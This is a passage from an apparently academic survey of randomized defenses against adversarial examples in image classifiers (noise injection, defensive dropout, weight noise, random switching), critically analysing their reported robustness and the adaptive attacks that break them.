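where $\theta$ holds the weights, $N$ is the number of training images and $\omega$ stands for all the noise in one pass. In practice each update uses one fresh draw per image. This costs about as much as ordinary training and far less than adversarial training.

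The defender predicts from the averaged probabilities, though, while training minimizes the average of the single-draw losses. Jensen's inequality connects the two. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and because that function is convex,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[f(x,\omega)_y\big] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[-\log f(x,\omega)_y\big].$$

If two noise draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average of their losses is 0.65, while the loss of the averaged probability, 0.6, is 0.51. Training therefore minimizes an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Liu and colleagues then replace the correct class with the predicted class, which cannot raise the loss of the averaged prediction. This step adds little, since the resulting quantity is also small when the network is confidently wrong. The argument applies only to accuracy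 on clean inputs.

### Noise as a smoothness penalty

For robustness, Liu and colleagues offer a different argument. Write $\ell(n)$ for the loss on one image as a function of all the noise values $n$, so that $\ell(0)$ is the loss of the noiseless network. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(n) \approx \ell(0) + \mathbb{E}\big[n^\top \nabla \ell(0)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[n^\top H n\big] = \ell(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

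where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise values. The linear term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The off-diagonal entries of $H$ drop out because the noise values are independent, which leaves the trace, the sum of the diagonal.

Liu and colleagues next assume that the loss is convex. $H$ then has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace lies between its largest eigenvalue and $d$ times that eigenvalue, where $d$ is the number of noise values. They conclude that training with noise is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty of $\sigma^2/2$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the input. If this constant is small, a small perturbation cannot raise the loss by much.

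This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the trace of $H$ measures curvature and the Lipschitz constant measures slope. A steep linear loss has a large Lipschitz constant but no curvature, so the noise would not penalize it.

For ReLU networks a weaker version of the claim holds. Take two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct one, and let $s$ be the gradient of the difference between the two logits. As long as the noise does not switch any ReLU on or off, the logits are linear in the noise, and

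$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = p(1-p)\,\|s\|_2^2.$$

Noise penalizes steep logits, but mostly on images where the network is unsure. The penalty's weight, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Training can therefore shrink the penalty by making the network more confident as well as by making the logits less steep.

The small-noise assumption is also doubtful at the noise levels in use. When Liu and colleagues added the noise to a conventionally trained network only at prediction time, clean accuracy fell to about 20%. An expansion around the noiseless network can't be accurate for noise that degrades its predictions this much, although it may fit better once training has adapted the weights. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* accepts that noise in training acts as a form of Lipschitz regularization, but doubts that this fully explains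 the defenses, because they also use noise at prediction time.

### Results under the Carlini-Wagner attack

Liu and colleagues evaluated the defense with an untargeted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for any wrong class. The attack measures the size of the change by its squared length, $\|\delta\|_2^2$, and its penalty $g$ is the correct class's lead in logits over the highest other class, or zero once the network misclassifies the image. They fixed $c$ at several values and reported the accuracy at each, instead of searching for the best $c$. The comparison includes three earlier defenses. The first caps the ReLU activations and trains on images with Gaussian noise ($\sigma = 0.05$). The second, defensive distillation, trains the network on the softened outputs of another network. The third retrains on FGSM examples.

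| $c$ | Random self-ensemble | Capped ReLU, noisy training images | Distillation | FGSM retraining | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.00% | 75.06% | 49.88% | 27.00% | 30.38% |
| 0.03 | 86.06% | 47.93% | 17.69% | 9.81% | 8.93% |
| 0.06 | 79.44% | 30.94% | 4.56% | 4.13% | 5.06% |
| 0.1 | 67.19% | 20.69% | 3.13% | 3.69% | 3.56% |
| 0.2 | 34.75% | 13.50% | 1.44% | 1.44% | 2.19% |

The self-ensemble is far ahead in every row, but its accuracy is still falling quickly where the table ends. A larger problem is that $c$ is not a perturbation budget. If the correct class leads by $m$ logits on the original image, the attacker's loss with no change is $cm$, so the attack never accepts a change with $\|\delta\|_2^2$ above $cm$. At $c = 0.03$, the largest acceptable change has length 0.55 for a lead of 10 and 0.24 for a lead of 2. A defense that only shrinks the logits would therefore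 look more robust at the same $c$.

Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the average size of the change, which avoids this problem. At an average $\ell_2$ distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against the undefended network and on about 20% against the self-ensemble. That distortion is small, about one pixel level per value if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. They also ran a targeted attack on a picture of a ship. It needed the largest change against the self-ensemble for six of the nine target classes, but a single image is not much evidence.

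The published version of the paper assumes that the Carlini-Wagner attack knows the randomization procedure, and adapts the attack to it. The usual way to tell this attack about noise is to average the penalty over $k$ draws,

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + \frac{c}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g(x+\delta, \omega_j),$$

so that the change has to work on most draws, not just one. With small $k$ the attack can still be weak. The earlier version describes the standard attack without any such change and has the same 86% at $c = 0.03$. Either the adaptation made almost no difference at that setting, or the figure carried over from one version to the next.

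Averaging the predictions improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points over a single draw when $c$ was below 0.4. When $c$ was above 1, at an average distortion of about 0.93, a single draw did better than the average of 50. Liu and colleagues conjecture that most draws then give the wrong label, so the average is wrong too, while a single draw is sometimes right. For example, if an image fools 70% of draws, a single draw is right 30% of the time and the average almost never is. However, a single draw's success depends on chance, so an attacker who can resubmit the image gets another try. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that ensembling is unsuitable for increasing robustness, since averaging weak predictors magnifies their errors and slows down every prediction.

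### Training noise and test noise

A random self-ensemble adds noise during both training and prediction, but only the prediction noise can hide gradients, because it makes them random. Training noise changes the weights. If the defender switches the noise off after training, the network is deterministic and an attacker can differentiate it exactly.

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation that tested noise in training and noise at prediction time separately. With noise only at prediction time, clean accuracy fell to 20%. With noise only in training, clean accuracy was good, but the network lost accuracy under weaker attacks than the full method did. They took this as proof that the ensemble at prediction time is crucial. However, the same result would appear if the noise simply made the attack less effective, so the ablation alone can't show that the ensemble is responsible.

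The capped-ReLU network is deterministic at prediction time, so its column in the table gives a rough estimate of how much training contributes. At $c = 0.03$ it kept 47.93% accuracy, 39 points above the undefended network, while the self-ensemble gained 77 points. The capped activations may account for some of the 39 points, and the training noise was weaker than in the self-ensemble. Even so, training noise probably accounts for a substantial part of the self-ensemble's gain under this attack.

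Some of the gain from test-time noise must be real as well, for a reason that has nothing to do with gradients. With Gaussian noise on the input, moving the image by $\delta$ only shifts the cloud of noisy images that the network sees. The two clouds overlap, and the averaged probability of any class can change by at most the part that does not:

$$|F(x+\delta)_y - F(x)_y| \ \le\ 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

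This bound holds for any network and any attacker, provided the defender averages over enough draws. For $\sigma = 0.2$ and a change of length 0.21, the bound is 0.40. If the averaged network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, no change of that length can lower that probability below 0.55, so the label stays correct.

The guarantee is of no practical use at the budgets common in $\ell_\infty$ tests. A change of 8/255 on every pixel value has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, where the bound is very close to 1. The self-ensemble should therefore do better under a Carlini-Wagner attack that makes small $\ell_2$ changes than under PGD with a budget of 8/255, as later tests found.

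### Adaptive attacks in the 2020 analysis

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* attacked the self-ensemble, which it calls RobustNet, using gradients averaged over several noise draws. On a ResNet-20 with 88% clean accuracy, 40 steps of PGD with 10 draws per step left accuracy about 10 points lower than plain PGD did. More draws gave diminishing returns. The paper concludes that the defense obfuscates its gradients by randomizing them, and that averaging only partly recovers them.

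The 10-point drop shows that plain PGD overestimated the robustness. The plateau is harder to interpret, since the attack's gradient estimate may still have been far from the exact gradient. One could check this by computing adversarial examples on the noise-trained network with its noise switched off, as the successful attack on activation pruning did, and then testing them on the noisy network. If accuracy fell well below the plateau, that would show the averaged attack was too weak.

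The same experiments included the Boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label and gradually moves a misclassified random image toward the original. It failed against the self-ensemble because only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified on the next pass. As with other gradient-free attacks on random networks, this failure is not evidence of robustness.

Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise in the layers gave almost the same accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. The type of disturbance also made little difference for defenses that alter only the input of a trained network, including deterministic ones such as image compression and reduced color depth. Against an attacker unaware of the defense, each of these raised accuracy from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The size of the disturbance determined how well it worked.

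According to the analysis, this recovery occurs because an attack that minimizes the change stops just past the decision boundary, where the prediction is unstable. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the input were about ten times higher at adversarial images than at the originals, so a moderate random perturbation often returns the image to its correct class. An attacker can remove the effect by moving the image further past the boundary.

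That attacker does not need to know which noise the defender uses. Adversarial images built to withstand Gaussian input noise reduced a network with Gaussian noise to 51.50% accuracy, and images built to withstand Laplace noise, a harsher setting, reduced it to 23.80%. Each attack adapted to the defense for only one step, and with unlimited steps, accuracy fell to 0%. Adding input noise to an already trained network therefore offers almost no protection against an informed attacker, and the self-ensemble's results depend on training with the noise.

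The placement of the noise mattered more than its distribution. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG-16, noise on the input alone or in the inner layers alone gave less robustness than noise in both places. Noise on the weights did worse than noise on the activations. Without noisy training, weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the network to guessing. Training with a standard deviation of 0.07 restored accuracy and gave some robustness, but clean accuracy remained below that of the noise-free network. The proposed explanation for the weaker result is that a network has about a tenth as many weights as activations, and the weights vary about a tenth as much, so they leave less room for noise.

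### Against adversarial training

The only adversarial training in Liu and colleagues' table is retraining on FGSM examples, with budgets drawn between 0.1 and 0.3, or three to ten times the usual 8/255. At $c = 0.01$ the retrained network scored 27.00%, lower than the undefended network's 30.38%, so this comparison does not test adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practice it. Liu and colleagues write that Mądry and colleagues' method gives a robust network on MNIST but does not work very well on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10.

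In later comparisons under PGD, the standard baseline of PGD adversarial training was more robust than the self-ensemble, which had scored 86% under a different attack. On CIFAR-10, a ResNeXt self-ensemble had a reported 40% accuracy under PGD and 87.5% clean accuracy, while an adversarially trained, widened ResNet-20 reached 46.1% under PGD at about the same clean accuracy. The six-point difference is only approximate because the architectures differ.

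*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* compared the self-ensemble with adversarial training on the same ResNet-20 architecture, using averaged gradients to attack the noisy networks. Adversarial training did better under PGD, and the self-ensemble did better under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The adversarially trained network was trained on $\ell_\infty$ examples at 8/255, while the Carlini-Wagner attack measures $\ell_2$ distance, so each defense did better against the kind of perturbation it suits. At $c = 0.4$, the attack needed an average distortion of 0.63 against the self-ensemble and 0.57 against adversarial training, a small advantage compared with the one in the original table.

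Combining noise layers with adversarial training worked best. The combination outperformed adversarial training alone under both attacks, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In most settings it also outperformed adversarial training with learned noise on the weights. This is the most useful result for noise layers because it shows a gain over adversarial training under attacks that averaged over the noise. The result still depends on the number of noise draws, and the noise levels had to be tuned by hand. When training adjusted them, it usually reduced them so far that the network became much less robust.

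### Noise inside residual networks

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) used a different theory to build a similar combination in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input, $x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathcal{F}(x_l)$. Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise after each correction, trained several such networks jointly on adversarial examples, and averaged their outputs.

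They treat depth as time. Without noise, an image follows a fixed path through the layers, and the network's output as a function of the image solves a transport equation. That function can be very irregular, so that a tiny change of the starting point leads to a different class. With noise the paths become random, and the average output solves an equation with an added diffusion term, which smooths the function much as heat evens out in a metal plate. This replaces the small-noise expansion with a bound on the averaged output $u$,

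$$|u(x+\delta) - u(x)| \le C\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha},$$

for constants $C$ and $\alpha > 0$. Like the overlap bound above, it depends on the $\ell_2$ size of the change relative to the noise. But $C$ depends on the input's dimension and on the network, so the bound alone does not give a radius within which the prediction is safe. A second theorem bounds the gradient of the output and improves with noise by a factor of $e^{-\sigma^2}$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the highest value in the paper's two-dimensional illustration, that factor is 0.99, a guaranteed improvement of 1%.

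On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 85.62% clean accuracy and 57.94% under 20 steps of iterative FGSM, which they describe as better than the state of the art at the time. Robust accuracy measured with this type of attack tends to be too high, even for networks without noise. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is Square Attack. Across 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 points in 13 of them. Most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lost between two and five points,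 including the one from Mądry and colleagues, which fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. A loss of two to five points would lower 57.94% to between 53% and 56%, before any allowance for the noise.

Noise creates further problems for AutoAttack. Its PGD variants make one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so on a random network each step depends on a single draw of the noise unless the tester adds averaging. They also shrink their steps according to whether the loss has improved, which is hard to judge when the loss is noisy. The AutoAttack paper found that the untargeted cross-entropy loss worked best against randomized classifiers. One possible reason is that the alternative losses compare the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, which can change between draws, while cross-entropy weighs all the wrong classes by their probabilities. The most useful result for a noise-injected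 network is therefore its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack with averaged gradients. A high score under Square Attack or the other losses is weak evidence of robustness.

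## Dropout and Gaussian noise switched on in a finished network

Random self-ensembles require the defender to retrain the network with the noise. Another approach avoids this by making a finished network random only when it predicts, either by dropping some of its activations or by adding Gaussian noise to its weights. Several teams reported large gains in robustness this way, mostly against attackers who ignored the noise or sampled it once per step. Attackers who averaged over the noise, or who pushed the image slightly further past the decision boundary, removed nearly all of the gain.

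### Defensive dropout

Dropout is normally a training technique. Each training pass sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. At prediction time the full network runs without dropout. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes leaving dropout on for predictions, at a rate set separately from the training rate. This is a different team from the one that built the noisy residual networks.

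If the test rate is $r'$, each activation $h_j$ in the layer becomes $h_j/(1-r')$ with probability $1-r'$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is still $h_j$, and its standard deviation is

$$|h_j|\sqrt{\frac{r'}{1-r'}}.$$

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the noise is a third as large as the activation. It is equally large at 0.5 and about one and a half times as large at 0.7.

The training rate $r$ is chosen to improve clean accuracy, while the test rate $r'$ sets the strength of the defense. A training rate of 0.7 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.5%, which can offset some of the accuracy lost to test-time dropout. Wang and colleagues describe the choice of $r'$ as a game in which attacker and defender know each other's strategies, and they give an algorithm that picks $r'$ for a particular network and attack.

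On MNIST, a dropout rate of 0.3 in training and 0.5 at test time lowered clean accuracy by 0.8% and cut the success rate of a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack from 100% to 13.89%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 43.33%, compared with 77.78% for stochastic activation pruning on the same network.

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights, the layer with dropout and both rates. The attacker computes gradients on sampled sub-networks, as dropout training does, without averaging over several draws at each step. Wang and colleagues attribute the defense's success to the large variance of these gradients. This amounts to gradient obfuscation, since the variance makes the attacker's search harder without moving the decision boundary. An attacker can remove the variance by averaging over many draws. For dropout, unlike activation pruning, the average converges to the exact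 gradient, because the keep probabilities do not depend on the image.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no perturbation budget, so it should eventually fool any classifier. A success rate of 13.89% therefore means that the optimizer failed, probably because the noise disrupted both its gradients and its search for the constant $c$. The lack of a budget also undermines the comparison with adversarial training, under which the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Adversarial training aims to make the attacker use a larger perturbation, and the success rate of an unbounded attack does not measure perturbation size.

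Dhillon and colleagues tested dropout as a baseline for activation pruning, using single-step attacks with averaged gradients on a ResNet-20. They added dropout to the activations of a finished network, trained other networks with dropout and left it on for testing, and trained others with dropout but switched it off for testing. None of these was more robust than the ordinary network. In the finished network, low dropout rates made little difference against small perturbations, and accuracy fell quickly against larger ones.

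They suspect that dropout training pushes all the possible sub-networks toward similar functions, so choosing among them at random helps little. This is plausible for networks trained with dropout, but it cannot explain the failure on a network trained without it. A simpler explanation for both cases is that the attack's averaging recovers a usable gradient whether or not the sub-networks are alike. The two experiments test slightly different defenses, since Dhillon and colleagues placed dropout after every ReLU, while defensive dropout uses only a layer near the output. But noise in more layers should have made the attack harder, and it still gave no benefit.

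### Disagreement between draws as an alarm

Dropout can also serve as a detector that rejects suspicious images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed running an image through the network many times with dropout on and measuring how much the outputs disagree. With $p_i$ the vector of class probabilities on pass $i$ and $\bar p$ the mean over $N$ passes, the usual measure is the variance summed over classes:

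$$U(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|p_i\|_2^2 - \|\bar p\|_2^2.$$

Suppose a two-class network returns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on half of the passes and 0.1 and 0.9 on the other half. The variance is then 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If every pass returns 0.05 and 0.95, the variance is zero.

The detector combines this dropout measure with an estimate of how densely ordinary images of the same class cluster around the image in the network's last hidden layer. The density estimate catches images far from any ordinary example of their class, while the dropout measure catches images close to the class but in a region where the network's predictions are uncertain. Feinman and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 90% or more in some cases, meaning that the detector had at least a 90% chance of ranking a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would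 score 50%.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including the dropout measure, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who knew the detector and its parameters could evade all ten. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, a Carlini-Wagner attack can evade the dropout measure by targeting the expectation over the networks that dropout samples. The attack averages its penalty over several draws, as an informed attack on a random self-ensemble does.

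The attacker can also raise the attack's confidence $\kappa$, the logit lead of the target class at which the penalty stops falling. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops as soon as the target class wins. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, so almost every sampled network gives the same wrong answer with high probability. This lowers the disagreement $U(x)$ without any extra loss term for the detector.

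The attacker has to change the image more to do this. Carlini and Wagner found that, of the ten detectors, five gave no extra robustness against an informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. None of the ten made adversarial CIFAR-10 images visibly different from the originals. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, read the same results more favorably and singled out dropout as the only promising technique of the ten. Both readings can be right, since a detector can require a much larger change that is still too small for a person to notice.

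### Noise on the input and the weights

In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed adding Gaussian noise either to a network's input alone or to its input and hidden layers, and tested the idea on small networks for MNIST. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tried it on VGG19, a large image classifier, with 35,104 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The 2014 description does not specify whether the hidden-layer noise goes on the weights or the activations, and Potdevin and colleagues chose the weights.

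They compared four schemes: input noise alone, weight noise alone, both together, and an ensemble of their own. The ensemble draws $m$ copies of each weight from a Gaussian centered on its stored value, with a standard deviation proportional to its size,

$$w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(m)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(w,\ (\lambda w)^2\big),$$

and combines the predictions of the $m$ resulting networks. Proportional noise disturbs small and large weights equally in relative terms, whereas fixed-size noise can wreck the small ones and barely touch the large ones.

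Input noise alone did best overall, which surprised the researchers. The ensemble matched it only with many copies and more computation. To keep at least 99% of the originally correct predictions, they used input noise with a standard deviation of 2.46 pixel levels out of 256, weight noise of 0.00047, or proportional noise of 3% for a single copy. The combined scheme used the same standard deviation for input and weights, so its input noise was 0.00047 of a pixel level, which is effectively none. It behaved like weight noise alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining the two.

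The study assumes an attacker who can read the network's weights and lacks only the random seeds. In the experiments, however, Potdevin and colleagues generated every adversarial image on the plain VGG19 and then submitted it to the noisy versions, so the attacks ignored the noise. The corrected attack on activation pruning also took its gradients from the undefended network, and it still cut accuracy to 0.1%. But that attack could change each image by up to a fixed amount, while several of the six attacks used here, including Carlini-Wagner, look for the smallest change that fools the network, and almost any disturbance can return such images to the correct class.

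Even so, some adversarial images still fooled the noisy networks. The researchers ran 128 copies of each defended network with different seeds and measured the share of images that fooled most or all of them. That share fell as they added copies but did not reliably approach zero, and they concluded that some adversarial images are nearly immune to this kind of randomness.

### What higher attack confidence does to weight noise

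Zhou and colleagues ran the missing experiment on a similar defense. Their Random-Weight network adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the trained weights at each request. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 84.0% to 83.3%. The attacker had the noise-free network and used a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack at four confidence levels.

| Confidence $\kappa$ | Average $\ell_2$ change | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with weight noise |
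|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 7.1% |

The defense looks very strong in the first row but gives almost no protection in the second. The attacker only had to make the change about 50% larger, without knowing about the noise or computing any extra gradients. On MNIST, a 20% larger change cut accuracy from 66.3% to zero, and on a set of German traffic signs, a 28% larger change cut it from 41.4% to 1.2%.

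A simple model reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose the weight noise shifts the target class's lead over the correct class by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. An image made with confidence $\kappa$ then fools the network with probability $\Phi(\kappa/\tau)$. Fitting $\tau$ to the 8.9% accuracy at $\kappa = 5$ gives about 3.7, which predicts an accuracy of 0.4% at $\kappa = 10$, close to the measured 0.2%. At $\kappa = 0$ the model predicts 50%, well below the measured 69.7%, so the noise seems to shift images at the boundary toward the correct class. The 7.1% at $\kappa = 20$ fits neither the model nor the trend, and may be an error in the published table.

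Untargeted attacks weakened the defense more slowly. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.6% at $\kappa = 0$ and still 27.4% at $\kappa = 20$, although the average change there was 1.99. Majority votes over 10 noisy copies were also more accurate at high confidence, reaching 50.4% at $\kappa = 5$ under the targeted attack. That is difficult to reconcile with the 8.9% for a single copy, because at that rate more than half of the copies can be right on at most 17.8% of images. The vote could exceed this limit only if the wrong answers were scattered over several classes.

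Zhou and colleagues also ran PGD with averaged gradients, as in the 2018 attack on activation pruning. With a budget of 0.03, the noisy network kept 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the plain network kept 43.5%, though an undefended network should have almost no accuracy left at that budget. Even at 0.08, about 20 pixel levels, the plain network kept 15.8%, and an untargeted version with 100 steps left it at 13.5%. The attack was probably too weak, in which case it cannot show how robust the noisy network is. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that a gradient averaged over randomness suits a fixed network poorly, but this is hard to accept because every draw on a fixed network is the same, so averaging changes nothing.

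In an appendix, Dhillon and colleagues tested nearly the same weight noise on their ResNet-20. In one version, they added zero-mean Gaussian noise to each weight, as the Random-Weight network does. In the other, they multiplied each weight by a random factor drawn from $\mathcal{N}(1, s^2)$, which is the same as the proportional noise in the 2019 ensemble with a single copy and $\lambda = s$. Neither version meaningfully improved accuracy under attack at any noise level they tried, and stronger additive noise reduced it. Randomly pruning weights instead of activations helped marginally at best.

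Their attack averaged gradients through the noisy network and used a fixed budget, so it did not stop at the decision boundary. The difference between the attacks therefore explains most of the disagreement about weight noise. The networks and datasets also differ, but the collapse between $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 5$ appeared on all three of Zhou and colleagues' datasets under the targeted attack.

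### Pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise side by side

The most direct comparison of these defenses is in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, which tests defensive dropout, activation pruning and Gaussian noise. Siyue Wang and Xiao Wang led both this paper and the work that proposed defensive dropout. All the defenses start from the same small CIFAR-10 network, which has four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers before the output, and a clean accuracy of 79.17%. The team tuned each defense to keep clean accuracy close to that level.

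The team applied activation pruning and dropout only between the two fully connected layers, and added Gaussian noise as in Liu and colleagues' random self-ensemble. The noise levels recommended for that defense reduced clean accuracy to about 60%, so the team used a tenth of them, 0.02 on the input and 0.01 inside the network. The test therefore covers only a mild version of the defense.

The table gives the share of targeted PGD attacks that each network withstood, averaged over several attack budgets, some very small. The gradient column gives the standard deviation of the input gradient over the noise. The last three rows are for the team's defense, hierarchical random switching.

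| Defense | Clean accuracy | Spread of the gradient | PGD attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.17% | 0 | 29.18% |
| Activation pruning | 79.16% | 0.03 | 29.40% |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 79.08% | 0.11 | 29.60% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 78.65% | 0.23 | 29.63% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.02% | 0.52 | 32.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.04% | 0.64 | 39.92% |
| Random switching, 10 × 10 | 78.93% | 0.74 | 61.03% |
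| Random switching, 20 × 20 | 78.76% | 0.79 | 66.67% |
| Random switching, 30 × 30 | 78.69% | 0.80 | 69.70% |

Dropout at moderate rates gained less than half a percentage point. At a rate of 0.7, it gained 3.4 points but lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, PGD and a variant that uses the Carlini-Wagner penalty as its loss both succeeded every time against pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise. The group that reported a 43.33% attack success rate against defensive dropout on CIFAR-10 in 2018 reported 100% a year later, after switching to an attack with a fixed budget.

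The team then repeated the attacks in two ways that account for the randomness. Averaging the gradient over 10 draws raised the success rate only slightly for all the defenses. Attacks on pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise had little room to improve, because plain PGD already succeeded at the larger budgets. Removing the noise and attacking the fixed network worked about as well as averaging, with a tenth of the computation. Each of these defenses produces its variants by disturbing one central network, which approximates them all well.

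In a pilot study, the team also tried Gaussian noise three times as strong, which lowered clean accuracy to 76.83%. Averaging made less difference at this strength, but the team warns that this does not show real resistance.

### Switching between separately trained parts

Hierarchical random switching has no central network. It cuts the network into blocks, trains several copies of each block from different random starting weights, and picks one copy per block at random for every prediction. It trains the blocks from the bottom up, freezing the copies of each block before training the next. While the second block trains, the first switches at random, so each copy of the second learns to work with every copy of the first. A 30 × 30 network has two blocks with 30 copies each, giving 900 possible paths that each work as a complete classifier. Clean accuracy falls by only 0.48 points.

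At a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded against the 30 × 30 network 51.1% of the time, and the variant with the Carlini-Wagner penalty succeeded 54.5% of the time. An attack on a single fixed path did worse against the switching network than ordinary PGD did. This differs from the results for pruning and dropout, and it suggests that the paths have partly different weaknesses. The gradient column also supports this. Gradients under random switching are only slightly noisier than those under Gaussian noise (0.74 against 0.64), but random switching withstood far more attacks, so gradient noise probably explains only part of the difference in robustness.

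The gain depends on storing many copies of each block. With five copies per block, the attack with the Carlini-Wagner penalty succeeded 81.2% of the time at 8/255. The 30 × 30 version needs about 30 times as much memory for its weights as the original network, although each prediction uses only one path.

Adversarial training withstood 56.6% of attacks at the same budget and lowered clean accuracy by 7.11 points. The team scores each defense by dividing the gain in attacks withstood by the sum of the clean accuracy lost and 0.002. The average scores on CIFAR-10 under PGD were 35.4 for random switching, 7.4 for adversarial training, 6.2 for Gaussian noise and 0.8 for dropout. The score becomes unstable when the accuracy loss is close to zero. If the undefended network withstands no attacks at 8/255, the 30 × 30 network scores about 72 there. However, its clean accuracy has a standard deviation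 of 0.23 points, and a change of that size in either direction moves the score to about 54 or 109. The score therefore makes the ranking of the defenses look more precise than it is.

These attacks may also overstate the robustness of random switching. All of them were targeted, and an image that misses the attacker's chosen class can still be misclassified, so withstanding 48.9% of attacks does not mean 48.9% robust accuracy. The PGD settings are a larger concern. The team lists 100 steps of size 0.1, and on a 0-to-1 pixel scale the budget is 0.031. A step of 0.1 is larger than a pixel value's entire permitted range, so after projection every value sits at an edge of its range, and the sign of the latest gradient alone determines which edge. The 100 steps therefore average out none of the noise, and even the averaged-gradient version relies on 10 draws in the final step. This was enough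 to break defenses built around one central network, but it is a weak test of 900 different paths.

A much better attack was computationally feasible. The network is split between its two fully connected layers, so the second block is tiny. An attacker could run an image through each of the 30 copies of the first block, then pass every result through all 30 copies of the second, to get the exact average gradient over all 900 paths. This takes little more computation than 30 ordinary backward passes, about three times as much as averaging 10 draws.

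Zhou and colleagues' experiments with pools of separately trained networks suggest how such an attack might turn out. When the attacker had one network from a pool of 10 and the defender predicted with a random one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.6% at confidence $\kappa = 0$ and 58.9% at $\kappa = 20$. That defense assumes the attacker never sees the other networks, which a white-box attacker would. When the researchers attacked an ensemble of 10 networks directly, its accuracy fell to about zero, though the attack needed a considerably larger change to the image than against a single network. Images made against one ensemble also began to fool other ensembles from the same pool of 100 networks once the confidence reached 10 or more. Switching between separately trained copies probably increases the change an attacker needs, but the 2019 tests were too weak to measure by how much.

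## Parametric noise injection

In the self-ensemble experiments, noise layers worked best in combination with adversarial training, but the defender had to choose every noise level by hand. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) gives each layer a coefficient that scales its noise and learns the coefficients together with the weights during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy under PGD from 39.1% to 45.9%. None of the paper's attacks averaged the gradient over several noise draws. When other researchers used attacks that did, the defense lowered accuracy under attack on ImageNet but kept most of its gain in a test on CIFAR-10.

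### A noise level that training can adjust

The noise can go on a layer's weights, on its activations or on the input image. Let $v$ be the list of numbers to disturb. Every pass through the network replaces each entry $v_i$ with

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $v$ and $\alpha$ is the coefficient that training adjusts. For example, the four weights 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 have a standard deviation of 0.22. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the value at which training starts, each of them receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.056.

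A network can make noise of a fixed size negligible by increasing its weights. Scaling the noise by $\sigma$ prevents this because the noise then grows with the weights, so the network can only remove it by shrinking $\alpha$.

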